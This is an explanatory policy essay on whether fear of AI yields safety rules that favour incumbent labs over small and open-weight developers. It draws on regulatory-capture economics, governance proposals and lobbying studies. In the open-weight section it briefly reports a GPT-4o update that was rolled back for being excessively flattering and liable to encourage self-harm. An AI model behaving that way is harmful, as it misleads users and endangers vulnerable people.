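# How public fear of AI can restrict individual access and entrench incumbents

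## The claim and the terms it needs

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have been writing safety rules for the most capable AI models. A recurring criticism is that public fear of AI produces rules that burden small developers, those who publish models for anyone to download, and eventually ordinary users, while governments and the largest companies escape the burden or even benefit. Those companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the incumbents, meaning firms already established in the market that a new rule would govern.

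The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, makes nearly the whole argument: worries about AI supply the moral case for regulation, compliance costs fall hardest on smaller firms and newcomers, and incumbents gain market share or the power to raise prices. By November 2026, this suspicion had reached the computer-hardware press. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, discussed the big American labs' warnings of risk alongside the cheaper Chinese models that were reducing the labs' commercial lead.

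### Four links

The claim is a chain of cause and effect:

1. Fear of AI creates a demand for rules.
2. The rules burden small developers and publishers of open models more than they burden large firms.
3. Governments and large firms obtain exemptions or other favorable treatment.
4. Access to strong models, and power in the market for them, end up in fewer hands.

Each link can hold or fail separately. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that public anxiety has fueled calls for legislation, and that lawmakers who rush may expose the public to industry influence. But lawmakers can also act on a security briefing or a real incident when few people are following the issue. Whether the burden is unequal depends on how the law is written. For example, a law that applies only to companies with very large revenues puts no direct cost on a startup. Favors can also come from outside safety rules.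 According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading labs want Congress to shield them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats.

Market concentration is the easiest link to observe but the hardest to attribute to regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and capital to keep advancing the largest models. This would be true whatever the law. The R Street Institute itself describes the market as contested, with five or six companies trading the lead and about ten more close behind. Its argument is about what threatened incumbents have reason to seek, and doesn't show that they have obtained it.

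### Open-weight and closed models

Training an AI model sets the values of its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls. Users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), so the developer can refuse or withdraw access.

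People often call open-weight models "open source," but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most developers keep the training data and process private. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of arrangements, from systems a company reserves for internal use, through hosted services, to the release of weights, data and code together.

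A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse, cut off a user, repair a safeguard or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the company loses all of these powers over a copy on someone else's machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month.

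The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise treats the release of weights as irreversible and adds that malicious users can remove safeguards more easily from an open model than from a closed one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that license terms offer little protection once the weights are public, citing the case of Meta's open models, which users allegedly put to military use even though the license prohibited it.

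Many safety measures assume that a company controls its service. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework because an earlier one, for AI models in general, often assumed that the developer could restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. A hosting company can verify customers' identities, label AI-generated output or switch off a model that turns out to be dangerous, though this may be expensive. The publisher of an open model cannot do these things for copies it does not hold and may not know about. If a legislature imposes such a duty on everyone, it comes close to prohibiting open release. If it exempts open models, the duty does not cover those copies.

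A third option is to concentrate the checks before release, while the developer still has a choice. Tse and colleagues take this approach and accept that it means precautions should begin at a lower level of capability for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can add controls to an open model after release. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes a ban on open weights but still expects them to need their own regulatory regime.

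Unequal burdens are poor evidence that a rule was meant to protect particular companies. A drafter working only from the safety evidence might allow a capability in a hosted model and refuse it in a downloadable one. Whether that difference is justified depends largely on marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds beyond what other available tools already make possible.

### From disclosure to licensing

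Of the regulatory tools under discussion, disclosure leaves the most to the developer's judgment. The developer publishes a safety framework that sets out which severe harms it considers, how it assesses them and what it does to prevent them. CSIS compared nine sets of rules, bills and voluntary commitments and found this duty in all of them. Incident reporting leaves less to the developer's judgment, because it must report serious failures to an authority by a deadline. Several American state texts allow 15 days, or 24 hours when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. An open-weight developer can publish a safety framework as easily as any other developer, but it often will not learn of the incidents it must report.

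An audit rule requires an outsider to check the model or the company's safety practices. Legislators have agreed less about audits than about disclosure, and in more than one state they added an audit requirement to a bill and later removed it. Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court makes the developer pay for it. Its severity depends on the standard of fault and, for open weights, on whether the original developer is liable for a copy that someone else has altered.

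The strictest tools control whether a model can be released. Under blocking power, developers can release models without asking, but the government may step in to stop a particular one. Under licensing, developers must get an authority's approval before releasing any covered model. OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023 for powerful frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Licensing makes the developer wait, and a firm with one product and a few months' cash can't wait nearly as long as Google can.

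The ordering is rough, since an open-ended liability rule might deter a small developer more than a quick, cheap license would. Governments can also restrict users directly. On June 12, 2026, for example, a US export-control directive barred people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

Thresholds determine which models or developers a rule covers. A compute threshold covers models trained with more than a certain number of operations, such as 10^26. A revenue threshold covers developers with annual revenue above a certain amount, such as $500 million. High thresholds exempt small firms from the rule as developers, but it can still affect them as users of models developed by others. For example, if the rule leads a rich company to withhold its model's weights, startups can't build on them.

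### Regulatory capture

Critics often call the outcome they fear regulatory capture, a term now used loosely in ordinary debate. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues based on 17 expert interviews, defines it as a policy outcome that runs against the public interest and was caused by industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a bad law that no company influenced is not capture, and neither is a good law that companies helped shape. Some industry influence does lead to good laws, because regulators need technical knowledge that companies hold.

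Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for proving capture. Anyone who alleges it should first define the public interest in terms that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift. A company's profit from a rule doesn't prove any of this, because companies also profit from sound rules and from accidents.

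Carpenter and Moss's cautionary example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law regulating railroads, because the federal commission satisfied popular demand for supervision while supervising very little. They argue that the letter, which writers on capture have quoted ever since as proof, shows only what one interested observer expected to happen. Similarly, an AI executive's testimony in favor of licensing is evidence of what the company wants, but showing what it got requires further evidence.

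Regulatory capture can leave rules too strict or too weak. Carpenter and Moss call it entry-barrier capture when incumbents obtain regulation that keeps newcomers out, which the economist George Stigler made famous in 1971. In corrosive capture, companies weaken the rules or persuade regulators not to enforce them. Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI have only entry-barrier capture in mind.

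The same clause can look like either kind. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described industry efforts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act as an attempt to weaken the law. Someone worried about small developers could describe that exemption as those developers' main protection. The two readings rest on different views of the public interest, and lobbying records can't establish which is right.

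The remedy also depends on the degree of capture. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the public still gains from the regulation on balance, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new scheme. Only strong capture makes a case for abolishing the regulation. Groups other than AI companies could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says a central AI regulator would also have to withstand the influence of schools, health care, lawyers and media companies, whose economic interests AI may threaten.

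The four-link chain can hold without regulatory capture. Frightened legislators could write a licensing law without help from any company, and the fixed cost of complying could still push small firms out of the market, which would benefit incumbents even though they never sought the law.

### Three kinds of lost access

Arguments about "access" conflate losses with different causes and remedies. A person can lose access to a strong model because the developer withdraws it, the price rises or a government excludes her. Open weights guard against withdrawal. Some open models run on a personal device, but others need specialized hardware that few people own, so many users rely on hosting companies for that protection. Any firm with servers can offer an open model, and the Manhattan Institute argues that competition among these hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing.

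A small firm can lose the ability to build AI systems. For a few firms, building means training a large model from scratch, which most small companies can't do regardless of the law. For many more, it means adapting a model that someone else has released. Tse and colleagues mention fine-tuning (further training) models for languages and professions that large developers neglect, and running a model on the premises when sensitive data must not leave them. A firm could lose much of this freedom even if it kept its subscription to a closed service, and the supplier of that service might also be its competitor.

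Some research on interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs, requires the model's weights, which an API does not provide. Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose release of its R1 model made independent safety research possible on a near-frontier system. But outsiders cannot repeat the training without the data and code.

A remedy for one loss may do nothing for the others. *Beyond the Binary* suggests that developers could limit downloads of scientifically useful models above a defined safety threshold to credentialed researchers. That would preserve research without improving access for individuals or small firms. A cheap consumer subscription improves their access but does not preserve research.

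### Four views of the claim

One view, which draws on Stigler and the economist Bruce Yandle, is that safety fears lead to rules that protect large firms. Another is that industry does influence policy, but mostly by weakening the rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, with "regulation stifles innovation" among the most frequent justifications. A third view is that the most powerful models should not be open to everyone, whoever profits from the restriction. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* takes that position for the top tier of systems only. A fourth is that wide access protects against concentrated power. The large companies are also divided. Masnick, writing on the technology site Techdirt in July 2026, reported that OpenAI and Google at first did not sign an industry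 letter defending open weights but added their names within days, while Anthropic did not. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether public fear moves lawmakers, what the companies have asked for, whom the laws and bills would bind, who gained from earlier regulation, and who could use the strongest models in 2026. The rest is about danger, because people who agree on those facts may still disagree about whether a powerful capability is more dangerous when many people have it or when only a few do.

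## The view that safety fears lead to rules that protect large firms

The economics behind this view comes mostly from a 1971 article by George Stigler and two short papers from 1983. Stigler explained how an industry can win a rule that costs everyone else money. Bruce Yandle explained why moral campaigners so often help industries win such rules, and Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs.

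### Why a small group can outbid the public

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry can earn more than it would in an open market if it can steer the government's powers to tax, forbid and compel. He concluded that industries, as a rule, acquire their own regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article is now the one most closely associated with the phrase "regulatory capture" but never uses it.

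Voters outnumber any industry, but Stigler argued that they don't stop such rules because objecting takes more effort than it is worth. A traveler can choose a train over a plane without deciding for anyone else, but a political decision binds everybody at once. Since people can't vote on every question, they leave most questions to representatives and learn little about them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs each of 100 million households $5 a year and brings ten companies $30 million each. The public loses $500 million and the companies gain $300 million. Few households would spend an afternoon fighting the rule to save $5, but each company would spend a few million dollars on lobbyists to keep it.

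Stigler used the American quota on imported oil as an example. By his figures it cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, and he thought informed voters would have rejected it in a direct vote. A politician who opposes such favors to an industry makes well-funded enemies, and the gratitude of people who each lost a few dollars isn't enough to win reelection.

Lobbying has a free-rider problem, since a company gains from a favorable law whether or not it helped pay for the campaign. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler adopted the economist Mancur Olson's idea that compact groups of producers handle this problem better than large, scattered groups. AI fits this description well, with a few very large developers and more than a billion users.

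Stigler also explained why industries often want barriers to entry instead of money. A cash subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it. He therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. A requirement to license AI models would also be an entry control, whatever else it achieved.

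Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. He found looser limits in states where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so trucks threatened the railroads less) and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation among states in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He then tried to predict when states began to license eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, and conceded that the results were not robust. Another essay in ProMarket says that Stigler "overclaims" in his famous sentence about industries acquiring regulation. In the truck study, the railroads did worse where they faced another organized interest, the farmers.

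### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle (1983) recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that in 1976 he joined a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. Many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that people from the regulated industries didn't always oppose expensive rules, and occasionally feared that he would succeed in getting rid of them.

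Yandle named his explanation after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competition for a day. The two groups didn't have to like each other or even meet. Yandle thought such coalitions did best when there was an "overarching public concern," such as alcohol, whose supposed solution moved money from one group to another. In the AI version of the argument, that concern is fear of AI, which lets politicians vote to transfer money to large companies when doing so openly would be hard to defend.

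Yandle argued that regulators also have their own motives. They want to avoid mistakes, keep enforcement cheap and stay on good terms with legislators, so they prefer simple rules that apply to everyone. His example was a rule requiring petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, when a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for less money. Applied to AI, uniform rules also hurt small companies most, because they make no allowance for size.

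Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" and noted that scholars had used it to explain things as different as antitrust law and the North American Free Trade Agreement. That range is a reason for caution, because almost any law has some sincere supporters and someone who profits from it. Finding both is therefore weak evidence about why the law passed.

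### How a costly rule can pay

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed when it makes sense for a company to welcome a rule that costs it money. The paper is about antitrust, and it compares raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out competitors and hopes to recover the money later. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in business, because a rival with higher costs produces less.

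Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm gains if

price rise × quantity it sells > its own added cost,

where the price rise is the one the rule would cause if the firm kept its output unchanged. The firm may gain even when this condition fails, because it can also adjust how much it sells.

The price rises because the small competitors face higher costs on each unit and cut their output. It rises more when customers can't easily do without the product and when the small competitors supply more of the market. If they supply only 2% of it, raising their costs won't change the price much. Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

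AI safety rules mostly impose fixed costs, such as writing a safety framework, hiring an auditor and paying lawyers, which are roughly the same however many customers a company has. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that economists studying the strategy of raising rivals' costs have traditionally concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output. A fixed cost doesn't make the next sale more expensive, so a small company that survives it has no new reason to charge more or sell less. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a fixed cost helps the dominant firm only if it makes some competitors leave the market or stops others from entering.

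### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a safety law costs every covered AI company $2 million a year. The table shows the effect on three imaginary companies, first with no revenue threshold and then with a threshold of $500 million a year.

| | Small firm | Firm just below the line | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 million | $499 million | $20 billion |
| Cost with no threshold | $2 million (10% of revenue) | $2 million (0.4%) | $2 million (0.01%) |
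| Cost with the threshold | nothing | nothing, until it grows | $2 million (0.01%) |

Under the law without a threshold, if the small firm makes a profit of 8% of its revenue, or $1.6 million, it would instead lose $400,000 and close. The large firm could recover its own compliance cost by charging one cent more on every $100 of sales. Even without raising prices, it could gain by taking on the small firm's customers. If it won all $20 million of those sales and kept 30 cents of each dollar as profit, it would earn an extra $6 million and be $4 million better off after paying for compliance.

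But this gain disappears if five large firms share those customers equally, because each earns only $1.2 million from them and ends up $800,000 worse off. Two small firms would have to close before each large firm profited from the law. These sums also matter little to a company with revenue of $20 billion. The theory is more persuasive if the company that closes would have grown into a serious competitor, or if the law keeps out a whole class of rivals.

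With the threshold, the small firm pays nothing and stays in business. The large firm still pays its $2 million, but no competitor leaves and nothing pushes the price up, so the large firm would oppose the law if it cared only about profit.

The firm just below the line has a small advantage over its larger rivals while it stays there. If it sells $2 million more next year, it crosses the line and owes $2 million, all of the extra revenue. At a profit margin of 20%, it needs $10 million in additional sales to break even. It might delay contracts, split in two or sell itself to a larger company. Most growing firms would probably pay, since the bill is only 0.4% of revenue. But if the law cost $50 million a year, because it required long audits or a wait for approval, the bill would be 10% of revenue and would fall on the companies closest to catching up. A legislature could reduce this problem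 by phasing in the duties as a company grows.

A compute threshold that only the largest developers cross when a law passes will later cover ordinary models, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that "today's frontier is tomorrow's old news." He would regulate frontier companies as a whole instead of individual models. A revenue threshold doesn't have this problem, although it can miss a company that has little revenue but a dangerous model.

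### The theory applied to AI

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI startups, used Yandle's terms in a June 2023 essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI needed strict regulation. His bootleggers were executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of a few approved vendors, protected from startups and open-source competition. He expected the bootleggers to win. He was also harsher than Yandle about the campaigners, and suspected that many professional experts on AI risk were paid to be alarmed. Andreessen had a financial interest in opposing such regulation, though that doesn't make him wrong. But he was writing before the EU or any American state had passed a law on frontier models, so his essay is a prediction about such laws, not evidence of their effects. David Sacks, then the White House's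 AI adviser, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in 2025.

The R Street Institute gives a milder and more careful version. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists, but says that many are undoubtedly sincere and that it would be unfair to accuse them of seeking regulatory capture. It identifies two motives that AI companies could have in dealing with regulators. A company that expects harsh rules may help draft them to get milder ones. The other motive, which R Street considers more important, is competition. It reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023, which benefits customers but puts pressure on companies that sell models.

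R Street also explains how large companies could get the rules they want. They understand the technology better than lawmakers do, so they can suggest legal categories that put the burden on firms that aren't part of the discussion. They have already paid to set up lobbying operations, while some of the people a bad rule would hurt haven't founded their companies yet and have no one lobbying for them. Public concern about safety makes it easier for lawmakers to support a company's preferred rule, because doing so looks less like a favor to the company.

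This establishes a motive and an opportunity, but the essay treats very different proposals as if they served the same purpose. The products of AI fear it mentions include bills that would let governments seize the assets of companies believed to be developing superintelligence, which no incumbent would want. They also include calls for a nationwide pause on building data centers. A pause would limit the leading companies' growth, but would also protect companies that already have data centers from those that don't.

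R Street's own publications differ somewhat on how much incumbents need help. The essay on bootleggers describes a competitive market that newcomers can still enter. Another article on the R Street Institute's site describes a few firms controlling chips and data, and business customers complaining that switching suppliers is expensive. It cites Adam Thierer, an R Street analyst, who argues that incumbents often write AI regulation because lawmakers without expertise turn to the companies they mean to regulate. If customers are locked in, incumbents have less reason to spend money on legal barriers, so the case for capture is stronger in the market the first essay describes.

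Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, asks what makes AI prone to regulatory capture. He defines capture more narrowly than Wei and colleagues do, as organizations with economic or political power using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* cites him for three features of the industry: rapid innovation, an information gap between companies and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Rapid change makes written rules go out of date, so regulators have to keep asking for advice, and the companies building the newest models are best able to give it. Metcalf concludes by calling for caution. He acknowledges that researchers, politicians and the public support safety regulation, and he argues that there is potential for capture without claiming that it has happened.

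### Capture without bad faith

Regulatory capture can happen without anybody lying. Ball writes that it often arises "almost sociologically," from ordinary contact between regulators and the people they regulate. In a complicated technical field, officials find it hard not to defer to those who know more. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists the usual routes to capture as gaps in expertise, people moving between industry and government, and influence over which questions reach the agenda. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on regulating AI through private regulators, adds that people qualified to work in the industry often also have the qualifications and contacts to work for its regulator. The two sides can then come to share a self-serving view of the risks.

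A new agency that must decide which tests a model has to pass before release might have few specialists and ask the leading laboratories for advice. Their engineers would recommend the tests they already run, because they believe in them. If the agency made those tests mandatory, the laboratories would not have to change anything, but a newcomer would have to build a testing operation from scratch. This could happen even if everyone involved acted honestly, and the rule might still be a good one.

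According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts Stigler's insight but states it less absolutely, pointing out that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. One of his examples is the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. So an AI safety law could clearly favor large firms and still be worth keeping, unless a rule that is cheaper to comply with would prevent as much harm.

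### The remedy: private governance

People who hold this view usually want government to do less of the regulating. R Street recommends what it calls private ordering, in which companies, associations, insurers and other private bodies make and enforce rules among themselves. Its main reasons are that developers and users know more than a central agency about how a particular model works and how people use it, and that if several organizations compete to provide oversight, one that does the job badly will lose its reputation and customers. R Street notes that voluntary standards bodies already exist and that insurers have begun to develop products for AI risks. It worries that public regulation will crowd out such efforts before they can grow.

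Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed making private oversight mandatory. Governments would set the goals and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. They argued that public regulators work much more slowly than AI advances and have little money to spend on better methods. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, added that a market would bring more people and capital into the search for better regulation. Jack Clark, who helped propose this popular remedy for capture by large AI companies, worked at OpenAI at the time of the first paper and later co-founded Anthropic.

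Ball credits Hadfield and Clark with the idea that government doesn't need a monopoly on regulation, but his version is voluntary. A government would authorize several private bodies to certify frontier developers. A developer that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care. In return, it would be protected from tort lawsuits (civil claims for injuries or losses) over harm caused by a customer's misuse of its model. Developers that didn't join would remain under ordinary liability law.

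Ball thinks this protection is reasonable because AI will become a basic technology that supports many others. By comparison, nobody can sue the telephone company for a swindle carried out over the phone. He is open to frontier rules in principle, because he thinks free societies have a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse, and that malicious uses are sometimes easier to prevent at the developer than to prosecute one by one. But he objects to a single government regulator, which every threatened interest group would try to influence and which Congress might never fund properly.

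The main weakness of private governance is that companies can capture private overseers too. *Both eyes open* favors regulatory markets but acknowledges this risk. If being first to market with a new AI system is worth enough, companies could find ways to reward regulators for approving it, and those rewards might exceed anything the government offered for honest work. The paper argues that many private regulators with overlapping responsibilities would resist capture better than one public agency, but it doesn't model capture or claim to have solved it.

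Competition among overseers can also make things worse, because the companies under inspection choose their inspector. R Street mentions credit-rating agencies as a success of private governance, but before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the issuers of those securities were paying them. An AI auditor might also depend on one or two clients for most of its income, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. And those with the most to lose from a careless auditor, such as a hospital that suffers a cyberattack, may not be customers of either the AI company or the auditor.

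Ball includes government supervision and safeguards against a "race to the bottom" for this reason. But supervision brings back a public authority that decides who may certify, and companies can lobby it like any other. He answers that competition reduces these problems imperfectly, and that they are worse under a public monopoly.

Ball's scheme could also reproduce the unequal burden it is meant to avoid. Certification would have a cost, which a large company could more easily pay in exchange for protection from ruinous lawsuits. A small company that stayed out would be no worse off than before, except that its certified competitor would be safer to invest in. The problem is more serious for open-weight developers, who often can't monitor how people use their models. If a private body required usage monitoring, closed developers could earn liability protection that open ones could not. Ball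 thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but he said it was unclear how this problem would be resolved.

### Testing the theory

If large companies use safety rules to raise their rivals' costs, we should expect them to support expensive rules, especially those with high fixed costs. We should also expect them to oppose exemptions for small competitors, which would spare those rivals the expense. Ball, who shares much of the worry about capture, doubts that the technology industry usually behaves this way. He says it has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory barriers against competition in recent decades, and that large firms have more often made clever use of existing rules. AI companies may differ, and their lobbying records could help show whether they do.

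A company's support for a safety rule is weak evidence that it wants to hold back rivals. It might expect a harsher law otherwise, prefer one national standard to fifty state ones, or have staff who believe the danger is real. R Street's defensive motive makes the theory harder to refute, because support for a strict bill can be explained as raising rivals' costs, and efforts to soften the bill can be explained as self-protection. Both explanations may be right on different occasions, but a theory that fits every response can't predict which one a company will choose. A company's position on the law's threshold is more informative. Wanting the law to cover smaller competitors fits the theory, whereas accepting a high threshold means taking on compliance costs that those competitors avoid.

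Stigler would not have been surprised by such exemptions. He noted that politics gives small firms more influence than they would have in an unregulated market, because they too have votes and allies. For example, the government gave the smallest refineries oil import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and gave the largest 3.8%. He thought this pattern was typical of industries with many firms. Regulation can therefore protect an industry as a whole and still favor its smaller members.

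A high revenue threshold removes most of the direct effect on startups, so it largely answers the simplest version of the claim that fear of AI produces rules to crush them. It does much less to stop rules from favoring some large firms over others. For example, a duty to withdraw dangerous models after release would be much harder to meet for a company that published its weights than for one of the same size that did not. Such a duty closely resembles Salop and Scheffman's product standard that excludes rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

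## The view that industry influence mostly weakens the rules

Many critics of the industry believe that AI companies mostly want weak laws and use their influence to prevent, delay or soften regulation. A large company profits from a strict safety law only if some competitors give up, but a weak law, or none, saves it money either way. If the critics are right, public fear of AI is an obstacle for the companies rather than a help, because it creates pressure for rules.

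California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required the largest AI companies to document and review a narrow class of advanced models. The bill gave them little chance to burden startups, but large parts of the tech industry still fought it "with all their might," according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. The governor vetoed it. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law site, found this troubling because US Vice President JD Vance had just attacked AI regulation at a summit in Paris. *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that Republicans in Congress tried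 that May to ban the states from regulating AI for ten years, but dropped the plan after Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support. These episodes fit the view, but they don't show how much companies contributed to the outcomes.

### Accusations of capture as a lobbying tool

A company that opposes a law because of the cost gets less sympathy than one that says the law would create a cartel. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture, particularly those from companies that stand to benefit. Their examples include Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and his venture capital firm's evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. They also cite Adler's 2021 study of how describing Boston's ride-for-hire rules as captured helped legitimize deregulating the industry.

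Boston's old rules may well have protected taxi owners, so that accusation could have been both self-serving and true. Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that companies have already captured American AI policy, or that all AI regulation must fail.

### What policy experts feared in 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 semi-structured interviews in January and February 2024, using a set list of questions but with room to follow up on the answers. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models at the time.

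Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or no rules. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and laws that put duties on the businesses using a model instead of on its developer. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those three doubted that it mattered. One said that AI developers weren't yet trying to build barriers because they hadn't successfully commercialized their products. The other, an economist, said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars.

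The first of these reasons is out of date, since the leading developers now sell their models at very large scale. The economist's point still applies to training frontier models, but it applies much less to small companies that adapt existing models, because a new legal duty could easily be their largest fixed cost.

Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. They named 14 goals for good policy, which makes capture hard to diagnose, although preventing harm came up in 15 interviews.

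The sample was small and not random. The researchers found interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and referrals, and sought a range of backgrounds and ideologies. But the published list includes nobody from a startup, so the people with most reason to fear barriers to entry were missing. No general-purpose AI regulation was yet being enforced in the United States, Britain or the EU, so the interviewees, like Andreessen in 2023, were mostly making predictions. The interviews are much better evidence of what a group of policy specialists worried about in early 2024 than of what companies have done since.

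### Influence over what lawmakers discuss

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other form of influence. It means steering lawmakers toward some problems and solutions and away from others. Advocacy, which includes lobbying, private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, and industry influence over academic research in 10. The interviewer had shown people a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most, so the counts partly reflect which mechanisms the table listed. They also don't measure how well each method works.

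Interviewees described several ways a company can set the agenda. It can tell lawmakers that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China. It can direct attention to chatbots and image generators, so that police and military uses go unexamined. It can turn a political argument into a technical one, where its engineers know the most. It can also publish voluntary commitments early, so that lawmakers treat them as the starting point for a law.

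The argument about China also relies on fear, but unlike fear of AI itself, it pushes policy toward weaker rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling safety oversight so that it can dominate AI. Abiri accepts that AI development poses real national security problems, but thinks they call for stronger regulation. A legislature acting on fear could therefore pass a strict law or repeal one, depending on whether it is more afraid of AI or of a foreign rival.

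Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that even genuine safety work can help a company avoid regulation. They borrow Wu's (2003) distinction between technologies that help companies avoid existing laws and those that help them influence future ones. Wu was studying file-sharing networks, whose designers tried to build software that copyright law didn't reach. Yew and Judge put safety evaluations, the tests developers use to look for dangerous abilities, among the technologies that help companies influence future laws.

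In Yew and Judge's account, a developer promises to add safeguards if tests show that its model has reached a certain level of capability, and describes those tests as rigorous. When lawmakers propose binding rules, the developer replies that the science of testing is too young. OpenAI called the science of risk evaluation "nascent" in 2023, and Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047 called its nascency "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." Companies then pay for more research, and government institutes help with the testing. This, they argue, makes the voluntary system more credible and binding rules seem less urgent. They compare the process to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a larger one.

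The two claims about testing are compatible, however. A test can be reliable enough for a company to act on as a precaution but too unreliable for a court to base a fine on. The science was young in 2024, so an honest company might have said the same thing. Yew and Judge show that a company can use the language of safety to resist oversight. They don't claim that the techniques fail to protect people, and they don't measure whether the argument changed any lawmaker's mind. The R Street Institute worries that companies will use the language of safety to obtain oversight that suits them, so a company's use of it tells us little about whether the company wants to resist oversight or obtain a kind that suits it.

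### Counting tactics in the news

Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, which is the closest thing to a measurement of industry influence on AI rules. They first listed 27 mechanisms, drawn partly from studies of the tobacco, oil and drug industries. These include lobbying, bribery, ignoring existing laws, exaggerating what a technology can do and getting officials to repeat industry arguments.

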